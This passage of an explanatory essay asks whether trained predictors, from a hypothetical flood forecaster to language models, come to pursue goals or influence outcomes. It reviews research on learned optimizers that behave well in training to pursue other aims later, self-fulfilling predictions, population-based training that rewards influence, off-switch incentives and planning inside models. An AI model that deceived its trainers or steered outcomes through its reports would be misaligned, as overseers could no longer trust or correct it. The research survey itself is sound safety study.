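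2. Its outputs can influence those outcomes, or what it will later observe. Hutter's sequence predictor fails this condition, however far ahead it looks.
3. It has a model of that influence. A subroutine that believes Model N has no idea that its choices could reach beyond the computation.
4. It chooses its outputs by using that model to compare their effects on its score. A forecaster could instead use a perfect model of the town's reaction just to find the fixed point, and pass up the higher score that a slightly false report would earn.

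A system that meets all four conditions has a reason to exert control whenever the expected improvement in its score outweighs the drawbacks. The easiest way to do so may be to splice a cable, request a duller assignment or make a slightly false report, rather than to dam the river.

The flood forecaster meets the second condition once the town starts to act on its display. Its engineers didn't design it to meet the third or fourth, and after they freeze it, it doesn't compute a score that it could have a stake in. The section "Does training for accuracy produce a system that pursues accuracy?" covers whether training could still produce a stake, a model of influence and a choice based on that model.

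## Does training for accuracy produce a system that pursues accuracy?

Farmers select wheat for its yield, but the wheat doesn't pursue yield. Training likewise selects the flood forecaster for accuracy by keeping the internal numbers that produced accurate reports on past records. A system pursues accuracy only if it chooses its reports in order to score well. Whether selecting for accuracy produces a system that pursues it depends partly on what the training procedure can reward.

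### One step of training

Suppose the engineers are halfway through training, and the next record is from a day in 2004 when the river flooded. For that day's gauge readings, the forecaster reports $p = 0.6$. If $x$ is the outcome (1 for a flood, 0 for a dry day), the loss is $L = (x-p)^2 = 0.16$. Training adjusts each internal number $\theta$ in the direction that lowers $L$. In principle, $\theta$ could affect the loss by two routes:

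$$\frac{dL}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial p}\,\frac{dp}{d\theta}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\,\frac{dx}{d\theta}.$$

The first term is the effect through the report. The second is the effect through the river, which is zero because nothing in the program can change what the river did in 2004. If the report is $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, then $dp/d\theta$ is $p(1-p)$, or 0.24, and the first term is −2 × 0.4 × 0.24 = −0.192. A step of size 1 therefore raises $\theta$ by 0.192, which moves the report towards the recorded flood, to 0.645, and lowers the loss to 0.126.

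Suppose that part of the forecaster pushes reports up whenever a high report would frighten the town into buying more gauges. On the 2004 record, this happens to push the report in the right direction, so the step strengthens that part. On a record of a dry day, the same push raises the loss, so the step weakens it. Fixed records can't reward the forecaster for influencing the town, because the later records are already on file and extra gauges can't change them. But if that part stays inactive on every training record, it doesn't affect the loss, so these steps neither strengthen nor remove it.

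Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a system trained by reinforcement learning needn't seek reward, because reward is just a quantity the training algorithm uses to strengthen the computations that led to it. A loss is likewise just a quantity the algorithm uses to adjust the system's computations.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, describes how a goal might arise anyway if training finds a program that ranks options by an internal objective. That objective only has to produce low loss on the training data, so it may differ from the loss. In the worst case, the program understands that it is in training and behaves well there because doing so helps it reach some other goal later.

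### Would a planner survive training?

The forum exchange that produced the formulas for $L_m(\mu)$ and $L_\mu(\mu)$ was about this question. The original post argues that a sufficiently general predictor will plan even if all its training data are fixed. Like Yudkowsky's argument about oracles, this one starts from the predictor's need to choose what to compute, so Cohen and Hutter's reply applies here too. The post adds that training makes those choices serve the objective, and that a predictor able to affect the world will naturally use that ability for the same objective, though it grants that this isn't logically necessary.

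One commenter objected that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment described above, would remove a half-formed planner before it became dangerous. An early planner would sometimes mistake a training record for a live morning. Suppose it does so on one record in twenty and exaggerates as the forecaster did on Monday, which added 0.09 to the expected squared error. Its average loss would then rise by 0.0045, with no later benefit to offset it. Training could reduce this loss by making the planner better at recognising training, but the commenter thought removing the planning would be much easier.

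The post's author answered that a planner that behaves perfectly in training has the same loss as a harmless predictor, so the loss gives no reason to prefer either. The commenter replied that the same is true of a program that predicts properly in training and then crashes or displays a picture of a paperclip on deployment. Anyone who expects training to produce a planner has to explain why it would find that program rather than one of the others.

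This puts the burden of proof in the right place, but the comparison with a crash isn't quite fair. Code that crashes on deployment does nothing useful in training, whereas planning machinery might help a predictor allocate its computing time or forecast people who plan, so training could keep it. There would still have to be some reason for the predictor to apply that machinery to its own reports.

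The commenter also suggested that retraining on live data should be judged by a third quantity:

$$L^*(\mu)=L_\mu(\mu)-\min_m L_\mu(m).$$

This is the gap between the predictor's loss in the world it helped to shape and the lowest loss any candidate could achieve in that same world. A predictor that makes the world easier to predict lowers both losses, so it gains little or nothing. In the bank example, a report of 1 has the best quadratic score but a gap of 0.006, while all three fixed points have a gap of zero.

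The author replied that a predictor could also close the gap by filling the world with noise, so that no candidate could do better than guessing. The commenter thought training would move away from such a state. As long as the outcomes contain any pattern, the next update improves the fit to that pattern and doesn't reward adding noise. This argument is reasonable for gradient steps, but it doesn't cover the case where engineers deploy several versions and keep the one with the lowest loss, because that choice depends on $L_\mu(\mu)$ itself.

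### The Predict-O-Matic

In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), the characters argue about a machine that answers questions about the future. The machine learns by something like gradient descent, and some of them worry that minimising prediction error will lead it to favour self-fulfilling predictions.

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that learning algorithms treat data about themselves like any other data. The machine's model of the world may include a box called the Predict-O-Matic, but nothing marks that box as the machine itself. The machine also can't use its own answer as evidence before working it out. Maxwell gives the example of a stock analyst who plans to write that a company's shares will still be overvalued in a month. The analyst realises that publishing this would make investors sell, and looks for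 a column that would still be true after people read it. A program that maps data to predictions doesn't perform this extra check unless something adds it.

Lukas Finnveden objected that a machine that could find self-fulfilling predictions would make fewer errors, so training would favour it. He and Maxwell had different training procedures in mind. Finnveden agreed that a machine trained on fixed records and then frozen probably wouldn't do this. He was thinking of a machine that makes live predictions and gets its loss from what happens next. If the training procedure tries random changes and keeps whatever lowers the loss, it will find predictions that make themselves true. Maxwell said this sounded more like reinforcement learning. Finnveden answered that engineers might set it up while believing they were doing ordinary supervised learning, because they hadn't considered that the predictions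 could change the outcomes.

Reports can also become self-fulfilling when the learner has no idea that it has any influence. Vanessa Kosoy gave an example with two outcomes, A and B. After a prediction of A, A happens 99 per cent of the time and B happens 1 per cent of the time. After a prediction of B, B always happens. The machine assumes that its predictions make no difference. It estimates how often B happens and predicts B at random with that frequency, $q$. The actual frequency of B is then

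$$q+0.01\,(1-q),$$

which is slightly higher than $q$ unless $q$ is already 1. Kosoy concludes that the machine ends up always predicting B.

The speed of this drift depends on how long the machine keeps its old data. If it refits to a large new batch each round, the gap between $q$ and 1 halves about every 69 rounds. If it pools all its data, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-0.01}$ after $n$ observations, so halving it takes about $2^{100}$ times as much data. The same feedback can therefore be important in one system and negligible in another, although the machine doesn't choose B for its effect in either case.

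Hubinger challenged the claim that the machine wouldn't recognise itself. He argued that if its data contain enough information about its own behaviour, it will need a model of that behaviour. Storing that model separately from the mechanism that makes its predictions would duplicate a lot of information. Training tends to favour simpler models, so he expected the machine to model its own behaviour with the same mechanism it uses to make predictions.

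Maxwell doubted that this would amount to self-recognition. Two staplers may look and work alike without being the same stapler, and a file-compression program doesn't compress its own source code especially well just because it is running that code. Maxwell and Hubinger didn't settle the disagreement. Even if Hubinger is right, shared machinery would at most give the predictor a model of its own influence. That is only one of the four conditions for seeking control, and it wouldn't make the predictor rank its possible reports by their score.

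Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, describes several ways in which his dualist machine could still produce self-fulfilling predictions. In one, the machine forecasts by drafting a story of the future and revising it until it is plausible. It has learned that a second machine is always right, and it predicts that an official will consult that machine before making a decision. A draft in which the second machine is wrong looks implausible, so the first machine changes the second machine's prediction to match the outcome. This changes the official's reaction and therefore the outcome, and the revisions continue until the prediction and the outcome agree. Alternatively, the first machine might start with a million drafts, one for each thing the second machine could say, and discard the incoherent ones, leaving only drafts in which the prediction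 comes true.

A stranger case, from a commenter called Bunthut, won Maxwell's prize. Suppose the machine predicts that the box on a certain desk will always give whichever self-fulfilling prediction leads to the most paperclips. The box is the machine itself, but the machine hasn't identified it as such. Someone asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a hundred years. A low answer would make them neglect those records and keep more on paper, which takes paperclips. The machine therefore predicts that the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling answer. That answer will be true once the owner hears it, so the machine gives it as its own forecast. It now behaves as if it wanted paperclips, because it attributed that goal to the box and based its forecast on what the box would answer.

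Bunthut's case shows that accuracy doesn't always rule out such a belief, since the belief confirms itself. But the case doesn't explain why a machine would acquire this belief instead of one about staples, or one with no goal. As a remedy for several of his cases, Maxwell suggests asking what will happen if people ignore all such predictions, and then asking separately what will happen if they take a particular action.

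### A learner that starts to invest

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether changing the training procedure can lead a learner to exploit its influence even if the loss stays the same. In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is revealed if the learner, given unlimited capacity and training, would learn that behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. It is "pursued" if the learner behaves that way. This is weaker than pursuit as defined above, because the learner needn't choose the behaviour for its effects.

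In the supervised test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. Ignoring any effect its predictions have on later numbers, its best prediction for each is 0. But if its prediction for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly 0 on the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a learner that always predicts 0 has a total expected squared error of 2 per step. A learner that keeps its second prediction just above 0.5 has an expected squared error of about 1.25 on the second number and 0 on the first, so its total error is lower even though its second prediction is less accurate.

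Ordinary gradient descent doesn't find this strategy, because the update to the second prediction depends only on the error in the second number, and on average it pulls the prediction back towards 0. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it ranks the learners by their loss on the last step, replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of learners from the best 20 per cent, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate.

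Random variation in the data can push a learner's second prediction above 0.5 for a while. Gradient descent treats this as an error, but the learner's loss is unusually low when the outer procedure compares learners, so the procedure copies it. Krueger and colleagues found that learners trained this way often ended up making the false prediction, especially in large populations, even though the inner learning rule gave no credit for later effects.

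Their other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. The rewards are as follows.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating on the current step. But a learner that always defects gets −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The learner is myopic, meaning its update rule counts only the current reward, so it should defect. It fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects, because it is then giving up reward now for reward later.

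The standard policy-learning method passed without the outer procedure. Adding population-based training led to frequent failures, which were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals. Some occurred even with an interval of one step, when the outer procedure compared only current rewards. This is probably because a learner that is cooperating now is likely to have cooperated on the previous step too, so its current reward is likely to be 0, while a habitual defector's is likely to be −0.5. The procedure therefore copies the cooperator.

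This correlation also caused problems without an outer procedure, in Q-learning, the method that DQN uses to estimate the value of each action. If both previous moves were equally common before each action, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But learners tend to repeat their actions, and if each action follows the same action more than three-quarters of the time, cooperating has the higher average. In three out of five runs of Q-learning, the learner kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time, even though its rule put no weight on future rewards.

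Krueger and colleagues propose a fix called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then passes the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, so it gains no advantage when the outer procedure compares the learners. Context swapping reduced the bad behaviour to near its original level in both tests, although learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time with a population of ten and an interval of one step.

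The fix didn't work in a more realistic simulation, in which a small neural network recommends news articles. The network earns credit for accurately predicting clicks, but each recommendation increases a user's interest in similar articles, and users who like what they see are more likely to return. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Above 60 per cent accuracy, it changed users' interests and the mix of users more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Below that level it changed them less, which suggests that only fairly strong predictors could exploit their influence on users.

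These systems are very small, and the researchers designed the environments to offer an easy gain from influence. In the news simulation, shifts also happened under ordinary training, and population-based training only increased them. The results are good evidence that an outer selection step can reward influence even when nothing in the loss refers to it. They aren't evidence of planning. The learner in the supervised test has only two adjustable numbers, too few to model the effects of its predictions.

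In an equivalent arrangement, versions of the flood forecaster would run in twenty valleys, and each year copies of the most accurate would replace the least accurate. A version that happened to exaggerate after heavy rain might be given extra gauges, forecast better the next winter, and be copied to the other valleys. This could happen even if its engineers inspected every gradient step and found nothing wrong.

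### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues try to design their training to close off all these routes. They train the predictor toward a Bayesian posterior $P_n$, obtained by updating a broad prior $P_0$ on a fixed dataset $D_n$. Their loss is zero only if the predictor matches $P_n$ on every question. The predictor may learn to forecast the effects of its own reports.

They express their rule against rewarding those effects as a symmetry. Let $\sigma$ be a one-to-one rearrangement of possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves every prior probability. It might, for example, reverse the result of every future coin toss. A predictor $Q$ is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same when $\sigma$ rearranges both parts of a question:

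$$Q(y\mid x)=Q(\sigma y\mid \sigma x).$$

Here $x$ is the information given and $y$ is the event in question. The posterior has this property, and the proof is short. Because $\sigma$ doesn't change the data,

$$P_n(\sigma y\mid\sigma x)=\frac{P_0(\sigma y\wedge\sigma x\wedge D_n)}{P_0(\sigma x\wedge D_n)}=\frac{P_0(y\wedge x\wedge D_n)}{P_0(x\wedge D_n)}=P_n(y\mid x).$$

The middle step uses the fact that $\sigma$ preserves prior probabilities.

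An example with a marker on a number line shows what the symmetry adds to accuracy. The marker moves one place left or right at each step. The predictor reports the chance of a move to the right, and any report from 1/4 to 3/4 becomes the true chance. The predictor could steer the marker to position 5 by reporting 3/4 whenever the marker is to the left of 5 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right. Every report would be accurate, so a test of accuracy would not detect the steering.

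Consequence-invariance rules this out. Swapping left and right preserves the prior in this example, so the reports at positions 3 and −3 must add up to 1. The steering predictor violates this by reporting 3/4 at both. But a predictor that steers the marker to 0 satisfies it, reporting 1/4 at position 3 and 3/4 at −3. The symmetry rules out steering towards a target only if it maps that target to a different one.

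This limits what the property could guarantee for a flood forecaster. Floods and dry days have different probabilities and different consequences, so no rearrangement can swap them. There are many finer rearrangements of future chance events, but they help only if the predictor can receive questions about the events they swap. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat and don't analyse how much protection remains.

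In practice, a predictor will break the symmetry just by making uneven errors, especially early in training. The formal requirement therefore applies to the training process, whose chance of changing predictor $Q$ into $Q'$ must equal its chance of changing $\sigma Q$ into $\sigma Q'$. A procedure that rewarded predictors for bringing about one of two equally likely futures would fail, because swapping the futures would change which predictor it favoured. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement is hard to check from a system's behaviour, and they leave its exact relation to the plain-language rule for future work.

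The design also moves the choice between fixed points out of the predictor. The predictor answers questions of the form "how likely is a bank run if the newspaper publishes 0.1?", and separate code looks for reports that would be true once published. If it finds several, it chooses between them by an explicit rule, which somebody still has to decide on but which people can read and audit. For the bank in the earlier example, such a rule could select 0.1 over 0.9 because publishing 0.1 makes a run less likely.

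### How rare are dangerous predictors?

None of this rules out a harmful goal that arises by accident, so Bengio and colleagues add a probabilistic argument. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it, with a guardrail that withholds risky answers, raises the log-odds of some specified harm above a chosen limit. They then sort predictors into narrow bands according to their loss. Let $R$ be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the internal numbers are random. Let $C$ be a limit on how many times training can multiply the dangerous fraction within any band. At every step of training,

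$$\Pr(\text{dangerous})\le C\times R.$$

This holds because the dangerous fraction of every band is at most $C \times R$, so the average over all bands is too. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies that fraction by at most a thousand, the bound is one in a million. If training can multiply it by a billion, the bound is 1, which any fraction satisfies.

The theorem therefore depends on both numbers being small, and Bengio and colleagues don't prove that either is. They assume that a finite $C$ exists and argue that it should be low because training has no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. But if planners were simpler or easier to find than other predictors with the same loss, training could favour them and $C$ could be large, even though the consequences of predictions played no part in training. The dispute between Maxwell and Hubinger is partly about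 whether simplicity has this effect.

The argument for a small $R$ is that serious harm would need many coordinated errors. In one example, the predictor serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and to harm a hundred users it would have to miss a hundred dangerous turns with each of them. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is $10^{-20{,}000}$.

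Bengio and colleagues describe the independence as a heuristic, and that number is tiny almost entirely because of it. A neural network uses the same internal numbers for many questions, so one flaw can cause thousands of related errors. If one predictor in a million had a flaw that made it miss this kind of harm everywhere, the fraction would be at least $10^{-6}$. Estimating $R$ therefore requires knowing how common such shared flaws are among predictors with low loss. Random networks almost never have low loss, so sampling them directly wouldn't work. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors, and note that this could refute a claim that $R$ is small but couldn't confirm it.

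The argument also covers only harms that need coordination. It might not cover a single false report that starts a bank run, or a flood forecast that is a few points too low. It measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, so it also doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal.

Much of the design has yet to be built. The dataset has to distinguish established facts from what people have said. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, for instance, the dataset would record that the website made the claim. Bengio and colleagues describe what this labelling must achieve, but they give no completed procedure for it and report no trained predictor. Their proposal is best read as an account of what would have to be true for such a predictor to be safe.

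The rules forbid feeding a report's consequences back into the same training run, but those consequences may appear as ordinary observations in the data for a later run. Successive predictors could then drift towards a self-fulfilling report, as in Kosoy's example, even if each run satisfied the rules. Bengio and colleagues partly answer this problem because their predictor must represent its reports as causes, so it could learn, as Kosoy's learner can't, that those reports helped to produce the outcomes.

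### Where influence can earn credit

The main training arrangements differ in whether they can reward a predictor for changing what it predicts.

| Arrangement | What training favours | Can it reward influence? |
|---|---|---|
| One round of training on fixed records | A good fit to outcomes that are already settled | No, but an unused tendency to influence can survive |
| Retraining on outcomes that earlier reports influenced | A good fit to the previous round | Not within a round, but reports may drift towards a self-fulfilling one |
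| Choosing among versions by their deployed results | A good score in the world that each version helped to shape | Yes, even if no version models its influence |
| Reinforcement learning on live outcomes | Reports that high rewards followed | Yes, for effects on the outcome being scored, and for later effects if later rewards count |

The last row has exceptions in both directions. Reinforcement learning on a fixed archive of flood records can't reward influence over the river, because the recorded outcomes can't change. A rule that counts only the current reward can still favour behaviour that increases later rewards, as it did in the Q-learning runs.

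Real projects often combine these arrangements. If a town tries two forecasters and keeps the one that did better last winter, it has chosen by deployed results, even if both forecasters learned only from old records. Picking the best of twenty versions supplies at most $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits, of information. That is enough to favour a version that already exaggerates after heavy rain, but far too little to specify a complicated plan. Population-based training repeats the choice after every interval, and reinforcement learning can adjust every parameter after each report, so both can build up a strategy that a single choice between finished forecasters could not produce.

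## What do these attributions say about language models?

Chatbot developers combine several of these training arrangements. They first train a neural network on an enormous archive of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This stage produces a base model and is one round of training on fixed records, much like the flood forecaster's. They then train the network further on example conversations, people's judgements of its replies, and tasks where success earns a reward. Someone who says that "the language model" has a utility function could mean the network before this further training, the network after it, or a character in the text it produces.

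### The base model, the character and the assistant

Suppose a base model receives the opening of a letter in which a mayor asks the town council for money to dig a relief channel. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Separate code samples one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating this several hundred times produces a persuasive letter.

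The mayor in the letter wants the channel. If we change the opening so that the writer is a rival who thinks the channel is a waste of money, the same network with the same weights produces an argument against it. So the goal depends on the text, and sampling different tokens could give even the same mayor different aims.

*Using predictors in corrigible systems*, a forum post by porby, makes this distinction for instrumental behaviour. (A corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off.) Instrumental behaviour at the "trajectory level" belongs to the text, as when the mayor flatters the council to get its money. It doesn't establish that there is instrumental behaviour at the "model level", which would serve some goal of the network itself.

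| Possible bearer | Utility function that people propose | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The score for predicting the next token | A different training loss |
| Character | Whatever the character is after | A different opening to the text |
| Assistant, after further training | Good ratings, or success at tasks | Different further training |

### "It wants to predict the next token"

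In an online discussion called *Does a LLM have a utility function?*, one participant answers yes, saying that the model "wants to find the best next token", meaning the most likely one. On this view, the utility function is a line in the training code, because training needs one to distinguish improvements from setbacks. Another replies that this line is the training signal, not a utility function. A third adds that the training score can't affect a frozen model after deployment, as with the flood forecaster.

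The first answer also describes the training signal slightly wrongly, since the logarithmic score rewards probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs. If "The river" continues with "rose" 60 per cent of the time and "fell" 40 per cent of the time, the best report is 0.6 and 0.4. The code that draws the token then writes "fell" in four texts out of ten, although a system that wanted the likeliest token would be expected to write "rose" every time.

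A better version of the claim is that the model wants a high score for its probabilities. Its implications depend on which text is scored. In the training archive, the author has already written the next word, so the model's report cannot affect it. But when the model generates new text, the next token is drawn from the model's own probabilities, so any report it gives is correct and, in the earlier terms, a fixed point. The expected logarithmic score for reporting 0.6 and 0.4 is then −0.67, while certainty about either word scores 0, the maximum. A model that pursued its score on the text it was generating would therefore become certain of every token, and a model that keeps reporting 0.6 and 0.4 could easily score higher.

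A defender can reply that the model's goal concerns only text that other people wrote. Such a goal fits the model's behaviour but is harmless in this respect, because no output of the model can make an existing document easier to predict.

*Using predictors in corrigible systems* develops this into an argument about safety, based on an ideal predictor whose probabilities never depart systematically from what the evidence supports. One can still describe this predictor with a utility function, but the function is broad, dense and shallow. It is broad because it covers every text the predictor might receive, dense because it evaluates each output separately, and shallow because only the current prediction has value. By contrast, a program that learns a game from wins and losses may make thousands of moves before it receives a reward, and almost all of those moves matter only for what they lead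 to.

Suppose a predictor raised the probability of "fell" from 0.4 to 0.7 because sentences about falling rivers are easier to finish. On the archive, this would increase its average loss at that token by 0.19 nats without reducing its loss on later tokens, so training would push the probability back down. The post argues more generally that any behaviour serving a later goal would have to appear as a bias in some prediction, and an ideal predictor has no such biases. An ideal predictor also has no reason to protect or press its own off switch, because the switch doesn't affect the value of the current prediction.

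Much of this follows from the word "ideal". The definition rules out a choice between several fixed points, and any tendency that stays inactive on the training text and appears only later. But porby leaves open whether training produces something close to the ideal. For a text that nobody has written before, there may also be no record to check the probabilities against.

The argument also applies to the network rather than to the text it produces. As porby acknowledges, an ideal predictor could produce covertly dangerous instructions if they were the most likely continuation of its input. The claimed advantage is that the predictor would have no reason to disguise the danger in its internal workings, so researchers would have a better chance of detecting it there.

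Butlin similarly concludes that base models are not agents by his criterion. He thinks the way people use these models obscures this. When a model writes a page of text, each token becomes part of its next input, so the ability to plan for later tokens would be useful. But in training, the model's outputs never affected its inputs, so it had no chance to learn from such effects.

Butlin's hardest case here is beam search, which some translation programs use. The program develops several possible sentences and compares their probabilities before it outputs one, rather than settling on one word at a time. Butlin doesn't count this as agency because the output is the whole sentence, and the program doesn't choose it for its effect on later inputs. But he describes a short route from predictor to agent. A base model trained on dialogue could predict how a user would respond to each possible reply.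 If developers added a way to evaluate the resulting conversations and used it to choose replies, the combined system would be taking instrumental actions.

### Reading the scores as action values

The mathematics of reinforcement learning offers a more precise way to find a utility function in a base model. Before a language model outputs probabilities, it computes a score for every possible next token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) observe in *From r to Q* that these scores can always be read as the action values of an agent maximising some reward.

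Let the state $s$ be the text so far, and let the action $a$ be the next token. The new state $s'$ is the old text with $a$ added. If the model's score is $Q(s,a)$, the probability of the token is

$$p(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{Q(s,b)}}.$$

This is also how an agent chooses if it values unpredictability in its choices as well as reward. For such an agent, $Q(s,a)$ is the total future value of choosing $a$, and the value of being in state $s$ is

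$$V(s)=\log\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}.$$

The reward for one token is what remains after subtracting the value of the next state:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s').$$

Rafailov and colleagues add a term to keep the agent close to an earlier model. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, use the version above. They show that next-token training solves the same problem as one kind of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the scores that make the observed text most probable, assuming its writers chose tokens by the first formula. They conclude that a reward function is "latently present" in any model trained this way.

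Suppose the scores after "The river" are 2 for "rose" and 1 for "fell", which gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. After "The river rose", the scores are 1 for "quickly" and 0 for "slowly", and the text ends after either word. The value of the state "The river rose" is $\log(e^1+e^0)$, or 1.31, so the reward for "rose" is 2 − 1.31 = 0.69.

Now suppose we add 5 to both scores in the second state, making them 6 and 5. This doesn't change the probability of "quickly", "slowly" or any text the model might write. But the value of the second state rises to 6.31, and the reward for "rose" falls to −4.31. The reward for "quickly" rises by 5, so the total for "rose quickly" is still 1.69. An observer can add constants like this to move reward from any word to any earlier or later one without changing the model's behaviour.

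The obvious way to remove this freedom is to normalise the scores, setting $Q(s,a)=\log p(a\mid s)$. The value of every state is then $\log 1$, or 0, and the formula becomes

$$r(s,a)=\log p(a\mid s).$$

The model gets a high reward for producing text it was likely to produce anyway. This is nearly as uninformative as the utility function that gives 1 to whatever a system does. Like other users of inverse reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues can't recover the writers' true reward, so they aim to compare two replies to the same prompt. The constants cancel in that comparison, and the reply with the higher total reward is just the more probable one.

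Even so, the comparison can be useful. Li and colleagues tested it on RM-Bench, a set of paired replies in which one is better than the other. Their method picked the better reply 70.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 70.1 per cent for the best of four reward models trained for such judgements and 64.6 per cent for the best other method that needed no extra training. It scored 84.7 per cent on chat but only 53.2 per cent on code, where guessing would get 50. Li and colleagues used a model already trained to follow instructions, so the result shows little about base models.

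Another of their tests is evidence against a single fixed utility function. The model agreed with academic preferences 77 per cent of the time when they told it to judge by academic standards, but only 30 per cent of the time when they gave it instructions for entertainment. The reward depends on the prompt, as the mayor's goals did, so it looks more like a property of a character than of the network.

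Their last experiment used the recovered reward to train a model further, and average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems rose from 33.0 to 38.8 per cent. The original model had room to improve because it maximises this reward only when the total includes a bonus for unpredictable choices. Without that bonus, the best policy is always to write the single most probable reply.

This difference can change which word comes first. Suppose "rose" has a probability of 0.6 and leads to two equally likely endings, while "fell" has a probability of 0.4 and leads to only one. The complete texts then have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The original model writes "rose" 60% of the time, whereas a system that maximises total reward always writes "fell". It chooses the word with the lower immediate reward because the rest is then easy to predict. Like the agent in the dark room, this system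 shows instrumental behaviour, which the original model lacked. In the experiment, a penalty for moving away from the original model would have limited this effect.

The gain in mathematics shows that a model's probabilities contain information it doesn't fully use when writing one token at a time. It isn't evidence that the base model was pursuing the reward before anyone trained it to. Li and colleagues call their results initial and argue that repeating the procedure would bring no further improvement. They also warn that the procedure could amplify a model's existing biases. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* finds that rewards computed from a model's own probabilities tend to generalise worse than those from a dedicated reward output, especially on unfamiliar kinds of data, even when both come from the same model and training data.

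### Explaining reward by prediction

Agents can also be described as predictors. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) models human decisions without rewards or utilities, treating people as if they completed patterns the way a language model does. In this model, a person works out what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation.

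A general construction is meant to show that this theory can explain whatever a reward theory explains. The text begins with a statement that the goal of some game is to maximise $r$. Later it describes the current state of play, followed by a question about what the player does next. A sufficiently powerful predictor will continue with the move most likely to maximise $r$, perhaps after writing out some reasoning.

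Leibo and colleagues think that reward theories and their own theory are both general enough to fit all the facts, but that theirs is simpler because nobody has to specify a reward function. They also think it better explains where preferences come from. In one of their examples, a person remembers many happy hours of listening to sixteenth-century Mongolian folk music, concludes that they are the kind of person who likes it, and chooses it again. A reward theory usually starts with the preference and derives the listening from it.

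That is a fair point about taste, but the game example supports their view less well, because the reward function is still there, written into the text. A predictor can reliably continue with the best move only if it can find that move, so a "sufficiently powerful" predictor may be one that searches through the possible moves. If each vocabulary can express everything the other can, we can't infer from a successful translation what is happening inside a language model. But the translation is a reason to be careful with the phrase "only predicts", because a predictor that continues the story of a skilled planner may have to work out a skilled plan.

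### Working ahead for later tokens

Researchers have looked inside language models for something that resembles planning. Most of these models are transformers, which compute internal numbers at each token and can use them when processing later tokens. Training adjusts the computation at one token partly to reduce the loss at later ones, so it can lead a model to compute something that will be useful only later.

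A language model may compute information at one token because it will help predict later ones, which Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call pre-caching. Under the alternative explanation, which they call breadcrumbs, the model computes only what it needs for the next token, and this happens to be useful later as well. To distinguish the two, they trained "myopic" models, in which training doesn't adjust the computation at one token to reduce the loss at later tokens. If a myopic model does as well as an ordinary one, the ordinary one gains little from pre-caching.

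They first built an artificial task that requires it. The model sees a series of random numbers. With probability $p$, the correct answer at a given step is a sum of sine functions of the previous ten numbers, and otherwise it is just the current number. There are too many sines to compute at once, so the model needs to compute each one early and store it. With $p = 0.3$, the ordinary model's loss was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, on a scale where always answering zero gives 1.26. The ordinary model still learned to store the sines at $p = 0.01$, even though each sine then had a 90 per cent chance of never being needed.

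The results were different for ordinary language. The researchers trained versions of GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, and measured the average loss per token.

| Version of GPT-2 | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Cares only about the present token, but reads the ordinary model's stored numbers | 3.26 |
| Can't consult earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowers the loss by 2.05, and a myopic model achieves all but 0.12 of that reduction. The third row shows that helping later tokens raises the ordinary model's loss at each token by only about 0.02. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explained most of what small models do. In a second set of models, with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching was more important in larger models.

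Later work on larger models found more specific signs of planning. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts that the model had to write a line rhyming with "grab it" and ended it with "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the internal features associated with "rabbit", the line ended with "a powerful habit" instead. On this account, a model is planning if it represents a later word in advance and that representation influences the words leading up to it, and improvising if it selects a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line.

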